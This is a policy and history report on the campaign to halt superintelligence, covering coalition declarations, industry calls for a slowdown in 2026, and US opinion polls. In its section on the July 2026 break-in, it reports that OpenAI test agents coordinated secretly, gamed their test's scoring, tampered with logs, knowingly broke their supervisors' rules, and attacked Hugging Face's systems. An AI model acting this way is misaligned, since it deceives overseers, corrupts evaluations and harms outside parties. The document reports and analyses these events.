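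In the launch press release, Russell tried to reassure critics that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, and the institute's newsletter that month also called the proposal a ban.

### The response from industry and Congress

AI companies kept working towards superintelligence after the statement. About two weeks after its launch, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence", and Fortune (2025) described efforts by OpenAI, Meta and others to build superintelligence too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's team, said he rejected the idea of a race. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to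 run away from us". The pledge resembles the statement's safety condition, except that Microsoft would judge the danger itself. There is no evidence that the statement prompted the pledge.

The Democratic congressman Don Beyer said that policymakers must consider the danger the signatories had raised, and a later bill cited the statement in its findings.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 political and community leaders met secretly at a New Orleans Marriott in early January 2026. The Future of Life Institute announced the resulting declaration on 4 March.

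*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings, covering human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and corporate responsibility. Among other things, the coalition wants:

- labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
- tests of chatbots for harm to users' mental health before release
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain serious harms
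- no legal personhood for AI systems
- no government bailouts for AI companies

The third principle, the prohibition on superintelligence, keeps both conditions from 2025 but requires consensus that development "can" be safe rather than that it "will" be. A convincing technical method might satisfy the new wording even if scientists did not trust companies to use it.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the main supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. By late 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. These totals are not comparable with the statement's total of 134,015, because the organizers invited only organizations and prominent individuals to sign.

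A poll for the Declaration suggests a reason for its longer list. *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters through web panels on 19–20 February. On the prohibition on superintelligence, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. More people agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (83%), and fewer were unsure (14%).

The sponsor's poll also used a loaded question. Respondents chose between two paragraphs, one combining human control with protecting children, families and privacy, and the other defending fast progress with narrow liability and few rules. Four-fifths chose the first, which the Declaration's website reports as a preference for human control over speed "by 8 to 1". Some who chose it may have cared mostly about children or privacy.

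### Whether the coalition diluted its demand

Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Kim had all signed the short statement in October, so the coalition's political range did not depend on a longer list of demands. The Declaration added organizations, especially unions, with their own members and lobbyists. Some of these organizations seem to have joined for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

The AFL-CIO's institute endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement, which does not mention superintelligence. In it, the institute asks for collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI. It also stresses the technology's limitations, which is nearly the opposite of the high-doom view. Suleyman also signed the Declaration, even though his team's stated aim is to build superintelligence. His signature is poor evidence of support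 for a halt, because he may believe that his work will meet the conditions, or he may support the other 32 principles enough to overlook this one.

The 2023 statement was entirely about extinction, and the 2025 statement listed it last among its concerns. Neither the Declaration's preamble nor its principles mention it. The Declaration warns instead of a "race to replace" people at work, in relationships and in government. That message may reach people put off by talk of extinction, but it gives them less reason to insist on a halt, since labor law or liability rules could address much of the harm.

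The institute's spending has broadened in the same way. Its Protect What's Human advertising campaign, which promotes AI safety rules in general, began in five states and has a budget of up to $8 million, up to 40 times the institute's grant to PauseAI US. In March 2026 the institute also announced that Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companion apps. This is a policy gain for the institute, but it does nothing to stop superintelligence.

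Still, the coalition kept the prohibition. The Declaration also says that developers must not design AI systems to improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown, and it sets no conditions for lifting that rule. A law based on the rule might stop some companies' research well before anyone agreed that a system was superintelligent. The demand for a halt has therefore become less prominent, but its content has weakened less. It would be easier to judge how much the unions and churches care about a halt if they had to choose between a law against superintelligence and one on chatbots or jobs.

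Later campaigns have asked for less than a prohibition. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by online video creators, calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The milder request may have made it easier for insiders to sign, but they were also responding to that summer's events.

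A politically broad coalition is hard to maintain even with a softer message. In March 2026, Humans First, a campaign group with a staff member who signed the Declaration, brought Bannon's ally Joe Allen together with a veteran of the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement at a New York church hall. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group relaunched a month later as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" seeking an America First AI policy.

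## The July 2026 AI break-in and company leaders' calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By mid-September, OpenAI had announced a pause in some of its training, and the leaders of four major AI companies had publicly endorsed slower development. Halt advocates had spent three years asking for something similar. But the executives called for a slowdown rather than a halt, and they mostly gave reasons other than the advocates' campaigns for changing their minds.

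### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws, and had put each agent in a separate, sealed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with its logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone.

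Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In their full report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, though press accounts often said the agents were after the answers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* also reported that agents had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

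OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days, so the public has an independent account of the agents' behavior that week but depends largely on the company's own 37-page report for what happened before and after.

### From the staff letter to the White House accord

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help build tools for a slowdown |
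| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the break-in |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and three rivals agree |
| 13 September | President Trump rejects a slowdown |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
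| End of September | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord |

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that the August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The September pause went further, and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company resumed work after 11 days and now trains its most advanced models without a live connection. These pauses are the closest any leading company has come to doing what halt advocates want, but OpenAI paused to repair faults in its own safeguards and planned to resume once it had fixed them.

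Meanwhile, its employees and Anthropic's were speaking out. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at around 10%. Fortune (2026) noted that these concerns had grown after both companies' models took unsanctioned actions in the real world.

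Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and then started his own AI company, so his agreement was not a reliable guide to what he would do.

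Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. He had complained in July that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist signed the staff letter the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Trump also resisted calls for a slowdown. He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed his position to competition with China and a preference for minimal regulation. The position was unpopular, since Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans held that view.

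At the end of the month, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He accepted more supervision but not a slower pace, although the heads of the companies had asked for both.

### What the companies meant by a slowdown

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. Its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies and countries might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged each of them from slowing alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that talking about "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown had helped the organizers get signatures.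 He quoted a count made soon after publication:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. A small minority of each workforce signed, but the signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter.

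Six weeks later Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman took the same view, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), expecting progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, went a little further and supported international work on deciding when development "should slow or stop".

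Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He also wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that lead at perhaps six months. If they were right, Amodei's second step could not gain enough time, and he would need the third, which he considered the hardest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Scher and colleagues would stop development before AI could automate AI research, so the two proposals restrict some of the same work. Halt advocates would keep that restriction for decades if necessary, while Amodei expects companies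 to continue building more capable models under it.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

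Three of the four rivals that agreed within nine hours were responding to a public essay, though the timing may look like coordination. A signed agreement to limit training would be easier to attack in court, which is a problem for the conditional pledge that Stop the AI Race is seeking. Companies that stopped because a law required it would probably be safer from antitrust suits, which gives halt advocates a practical reason to seek legislation rather than pledges. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption for safety agreements, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

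### Signs of influence from halt advocates

Amodei links to the pause letter in his essay, but only to reject it. He wrote that slowing AI "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which came from a campaign. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the break-in had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do.

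Amodei's argument also depends on the premise that studying today's models, which he calls a "gold mine of insight", will help developers make much stronger ones safe. MIRI disputes that premise. Someone could accept everything in Amodei's essay and still reject the high-doom view.

Halt advocates do not appear to have shaped the staff letter much either. It does not mention extinction or any campaign group. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but accused the signatories of understating the danger, which suggests he did not help draft it. One OpenAI employee who opposed stopping described it as the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Dean Ball, who had criticized the Superintelligence Statement for not explaining how a prohibition would work, is now at OpenAI and signed the letter, which asks the government to work out how a slowdown could work.

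Some signatories sounded much closer to the campaigners. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. A Google DeepMind employee argued that tests can show whether an AI system behaves well now but not whether it will later, when it matters. MIRI has made much the same argument for years, but the employee did not say whether it came from MIRI, other safety researchers or daily work.

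The dates suggest that industry insiders did more to prompt the letter than the campaigners or the break-in did. The Next Web traced it to Anthropic's call in June, before the attack, for a verifiable way to pause. The organizers had probably also begun collecting signatures before the public knew about the attack. The 2023 pause letter had quoted OpenAI on the possible need to limit growth, so the campaigners had borrowed that idea from the industry.

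Researchers were also worried about AI before the campaign began. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, before the pause letter. Fortune reported that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

Campaigners may have had more effect by making the alternative to a voluntary slowdown look worse. Berkowitz thought putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose, and cited Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban as the extreme case. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, and Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed him earlier in the year. This would be a radical flank effect, in which the demand for a ban makes embedded evaluators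 seem a modest request. But no executive has said the bill changed his mind, and the companies had other political reasons to act, since data centers were unpopular and the midterm elections were 51 days away.

Other critics saw the calls as ordinary self-interest. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would regard the calls as "another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slower race would suit the leader, but that motive explains less about Altman, who was behind and said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale to work on safety.

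### Whether campaigners prepared the ground

The break-in did little damage, and Amodei conceded that it was easy to dismiss. But he feared that a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A minor accident could look like a warning of catastrophe only to people who accepted that reasoning. Halt advocates had been making the same case to the public since 2023, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included a story about an AI model that spreads through company networks. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by an investigator, called the incident "a major warning shot", a term AI safety researchers had long used for an accident that might prompt action in time.

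This is a good argument for the influence of AI safety research as a whole, but a weaker one for the influence of halt advocates, who are only part of that community. The investigators had read the agents' messages and could see without a campaigner's help why hundreds of agents secretly working together was alarming. Legislators and journalists had less information, so they were more likely to rely on an explanation they had already heard.

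The timing does not fit very well with the rival claim that the accident would have had the same effect without any campaign. The public knew about the break-in by late July, but the four executives did not endorse a slowdown until 12 September. In between came METR's findings, Sanders's bill and Coxon's resignation, which attracted more attention than the accident itself. Although the resignation was the act of an insider rather than a campaign, the sequence still suggests that the accident would not have had the same effect without people to interpret it.

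Chinese developers could read about the same break-in, but Berkowitz found no similar urge to stop among them. They had heard much less from Western campaigners, which is consistent with the idea that the campaign made company leaders elsewhere more willing to call for a slowdown. But other differences could also explain the contrast: Chinese developers were trying to catch up, worked under a different government and had not suffered the break-in themselves.

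Campaigners probably made the alarming interpretation more familiar, especially to politicians, but the accident and insiders' calls for a slowdown better explain why industry opinion shifted that summer.

### Whether warnings about superintelligence fed the race

Some critics say the campaigners' influence has been real and harmful, because years of warnings about superintelligence advertised it and helped draw talent and money into building it. The best-known support for this charge comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

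The history partly bears him out:

- DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference run by the institute now called MIRI.
- In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. They helped found OpenAI that December.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

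Fear of superintelligence, or of the wrong people building it, seems to have encouraged some of these decisions. Amodei founded Anthropic to show rivals how to build AI carefully, which works best when the company is ahead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Yudkowsky answers that the founders drew the wrong conclusion from the danger. In 2021 he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by turning a shared problem into a contest. It is fair to separate the warnings from the conclusion the founders drew, but the people who gave the warnings still bear some responsibility, because they could have foreseen that some readers would believe superintelligence was possible and ignore the advice not to build it.

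A better defense is that the race had other causes. Faster chips and breakthroughs in image recognition around 2012 had already convinced large companies that AI would be profitable. Amodei says he entered the field in 2014 because its progress persuaded him that it could speed up medical research. Without the warnings, some companies might have started later or had different founders, but Google would still have had strong reasons to invest.

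In its report on Sanders's bill, Axios noted a current version of the same complaint, that talk of doom is hype for the industry. But Altman's examples all predate the campaign to halt AI, and by March 2023 investors had already seen from ChatGPT what the technology could do.

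## What opinion polls show from 2023 to 2026

In April 2026, Americans were about as worried that AI would end the human race as they had been three years earlier. Their concern fell for more than a year after the 2023 open letters and rose again in 2025. By September 2026 it had climbed sharply among liberals but not among conservatives. Most Americans now want AI development to slow down, and about three in ten want companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Far fewer put AI at the top of their political priorities. When AI affected votes in the November 2026 midterms, voters' main complaint was about data centers.

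### Concern about extinction since the first open letter

Long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The longest series about extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans on its opt-in panel how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Interview dates | People | Very or somewhat concerned | Main campaign events since the previous poll |
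|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article, days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Extinction statement |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | PauseAI protests in 13 countries |
| March 2025 | About 1,100 | 37% | None |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | None |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Superintelligence Statement; Pro-Human AI Declaration |

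YouGov polled people within a week of the pause letter's publication (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). By its November poll, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, concern had fallen by three points, and the share who were not very or not at all concerned had risen from 40% to 47%. A year later, concern had fallen another seven points to 36%, the lowest level recorded (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). The three-point fall was almost small enough to be due to chance, but the seven-point fall was too large.

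Fewer people were worried about extinction at the end of 2024 than in the week after the pause letter, so the letters did not start a steady rise in concern. They may still have had an effect. YouGov had not asked the question before the pause letter, so its polls cannot show whether the letter raised concern quickly and then lost its influence as the headlines faded. Concern might also have fallen further without the extinction statement.

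The high initial level of concern was probably not caused by the questionnaire's design. YouGov first asked about extinction just after telling people that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity". In a second poll a few days later, it moved that prompt to a later question, asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly be one. The share concerned about AI was again 46%.

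Americans may have got used to AI during 2023 and 2024. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward the technology improved for two years, then became less positive in 2026, most of all among young adults. This shift came later than the one in YouGov's polls, but Gallup asked about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, not about extinction.

Concern was rising again before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Superintelligence Statement appeared in autumn 2025. YouGov (2025) reported an increase from 37% in March to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) reported 45% in April 2026. The two-point rise between June and April is well within the margin of error, so the polls show no clear effect of the book or the statement on national opinion, though an effect of a few points could have gone undetected.

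Pew Research Center (2026), which uses a probability panel, also found little change over almost the same period. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later.

### Whether the 2025 rise was real

YouGov's six-point increase between March and June 2025 looks clear, but each poll covered only about 1,100 people. The standard error of the difference shows how far apart two polls would typically be through chance alone:

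SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who were concerned, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people asked. Putting in 37%, 43% and 1,100 people for each poll gives:

SE = √[(0.37 × 0.63 + 0.43 × 0.57)/1,100] ≈ 0.021

The standard error is therefore about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.1 points (1.96 × 2.1). The six-point rise is larger than this margin.

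This calculation treats both polls as simple random samples, which they were not. YouGov weights some respondents much more heavily than others, which makes the results less stable. A simple random sample of 1,112 people would have a margin of error of 2.9 points, but YouGov put the margin for its June poll at about 4 points, or 1.36 times as much. Applying the same factor to the difference between the polls raises its standard error to about 2.8 points and its margin to 5.6. The rise is still slightly larger than that margin. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

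YouGov's margin of error for April 2026 is wider than the simple margin because YouGov weighted the responses. The weights averaged 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.809. A common approximation is to multiply the simple margin of 2.96 points by √(1 + 0.809²), or 1.29, which gives the 3.8 points that YouGov stated. The sample of 1,099 people was therefore as informative as about 660 people chosen at random.

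Rounding adds some doubt, because a six-point gap between whole percentages could be as small as five points before rounding, which is less than the margin.

The rise in fear of extinction is more believable because other negative views of AI rose too. Between March and June, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively went from 40% to 47%, and the share who distrusted its accuracy went from 43% to 50%. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each grew by about five points. Americans were probably becoming more negative about AI in general. A campaign focused on extinction would more likely have raised only the fear of extinction.

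Quinnipiac University's polls show a similar change over a longer period. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A majority therefore already held this view before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, the share was 53%, so the summer's accidents and the insiders' warnings had not increased it.

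### The growing gap between liberals and conservatives

In August 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to believe AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (75% and 78%), according to another YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Three years later, the two groups' views had diverged.

| Question | Date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
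| Same question | April 2026 | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% |
| Same question | September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| AI risks are very serious | 18–21 September 2026 | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September 2026 | Democrats 76% | Republicans 54% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
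| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | September 2026 | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% |

The 2023 and September 2026 figures for extinction come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point increase among liberals is too large to be a sampling accident. Even with only 250 liberals in each poll, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 11 points. But liberals make up only about a quarter of US adults, so their increase alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

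The gap probably opened during the summer of 2026. In April, Democrats were four points more concerned than Republicans, a difference that chance could easily explain. Party and ideology overlap a great deal, though they are not the same. The break-in, the AI employees' letter and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence all came between April and September. Later in September, 53% of Democrats thought AI risks were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

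Party loyalty may explain the split, since people often take their position on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. President Trump favored light regulation, while Sanders wanted a ban. Trump openly rejected a slowdown on 13 September, which could explain some of the gaps in polls taken later that month, but YouGov may have asked its question about extinction before that date.

Liberals also had other reasons to dislike AI. In a survey in February and March 2026, YouGov found that 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 70% and 44% about its effect on economic inequality. Someone already angry about data centers or powerful technology companies may be quicker to believe that the same companies could get everyone killed.

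Personal experience with AI is a less convincing explanation. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. Conservatives may therefore have found AI less frightening because they knew it better. But using AI did not seem to reassure people in April 2023, when 63% of those who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. Liberals may also avoid AI because they already distrust it.

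Halt advocates cannot claim much credit for the change unless they can explain why it happened among liberals but not conservatives. Concern among conservatives was one point lower in September 2026 than in 2023, even though the campaign had recruited prominent conservatives. Its warnings may have reached liberals more effectively, but partisan politics and the summer's news would explain the split at least as well.

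It also makes a law harder to pass, because a cause associated with one party tends to lose votes in the other. But more than half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to want the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The 17% of Americans who are "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity are evenly divided between Harris and Trump voters.

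### Support for slowing, stopping or banning AI

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in September 2026, when the break-in and the warnings from company insiders were still in the news.

| Pollster | Interview dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults on a probability panel, margin 2.9 points | 64% say AI is developing too fast, a quarter about right, 8% too slowly |
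| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 30% would stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow it down |
| Politico | September | More than 2,000 adults | 48% would pause development |

AP-NORC is a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Its result, reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, is the most reliable of the three as a measure of national opinion. But it is also the hardest to turn into a policy, because a person who thinks AI is developing too fast could want anything from better labels to a permanent ban.

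Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more useful figures because people had to choose among four policies for AI companies. More than three-quarters wanted development to slow or stop, and slowing was clearly the more popular choice. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they also preferred slowing development to stopping it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

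Not all of the 30% who chose to stop support what halt advocates want. The halt in Quinnipiac's option would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, whereas the Superintelligence Statement sets two stricter conditions for lifting its ban. But Quinnipiac's option covered "powerful AI systems" in general, so it would affect far more of the industry than a ban limited to superintelligence.

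In a Politico poll, 48% of people agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The alternative was to continue because of AI's possible benefits, which 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters preferred. Politico didn't offer the option of slowing down, so some people who would have chosen it in Quinnipiac's poll probably chose a pause.

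Since the campaign began, most Americans have usually said yes when pollsters asked only whether they supported a pause or ban. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause and 13% opposed it. The firm's second poll that month found lower support, but still a majority. Later in 2023, the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that studies attitudes toward animals and AI, found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence at least until it was safe.

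These questions differ too much to form a trend. They do show that most Americans were willing to endorse a pause within days of hearing about the idea, so it is difficult to credit later campaigns with creating that majority.

Regulation is more popular than any kind of halt. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Most Americans already wanted more regulation in April 2026, when a YouGov poll found that 48% wanted much more and another 27% wanted somewhat more.

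The public's reasons for wanting restrictions also differ from MIRI's. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried that people would use AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried that autonomous AI agents would do the harm. A ban on superintelligence would mainly address the second, less common worry. Much of the misuse that people worry about requires only existing AI, though campaigners could argue that a ban would also keep a dangerous tool from criminals.

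### How wording changes the answer

Depending on the question, a newspaper could report that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI, or only one in six.

| What people said | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| See at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | About 67% |
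| AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | April 2026 | 45% |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of the three most likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |

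The figures differ partly because of timing, since the two highest are from the same alarming month, and partly because of wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which a person can accept while thinking the danger is remote. YouGov's main question is about AI actually ending the human race. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 45% from April would greatly exaggerate how much opinion changed over the summer.

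Asking about likelihood instead of concern sometimes makes little difference. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. In the same survey, the gap was larger for an act of God, which 62% thought was likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about, perhaps because religious people accept an end they expect God to bring about.

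Naming a particular danger can make people more worried. AI is a technology, so logically at least as many people should be concerned about "a technology" ending humanity as about AI doing so. YouGov found four points fewer, although chance could account for that difference. The pattern was clearer in April 2023, when 43% were concerned about the end of the human race before YouGov mentioned any causes, and 66% were concerned when it then asked about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader possibility that includes it.

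Some people will also express concern about almost anything a pollster suggests. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats listed. Concern about AI was almost twice as common as concern about aliens, at 46%, so it is still meaningful, but some of those respondents were probably showing general anxiety or a willingness to agree.

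Limiting the number of answers people can choose makes them compare threats. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 16% chose robots or AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI causing extinction. AI had also ranked fifth when YouGov asked about concern in April 2023, though the percentages were very different.

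Britons had answered the list question similarly in the 2023 survey taken just after the extinction statement, when 17% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. The American figures are from two years later, but the resemblance suggests that people in the two countries see the danger in much the same way. In September 2026, after a week of warnings from the industry, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain too. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question measures whether people think extinction could happen rather than how much it worries them, so the answers would not be comparable with the American series.

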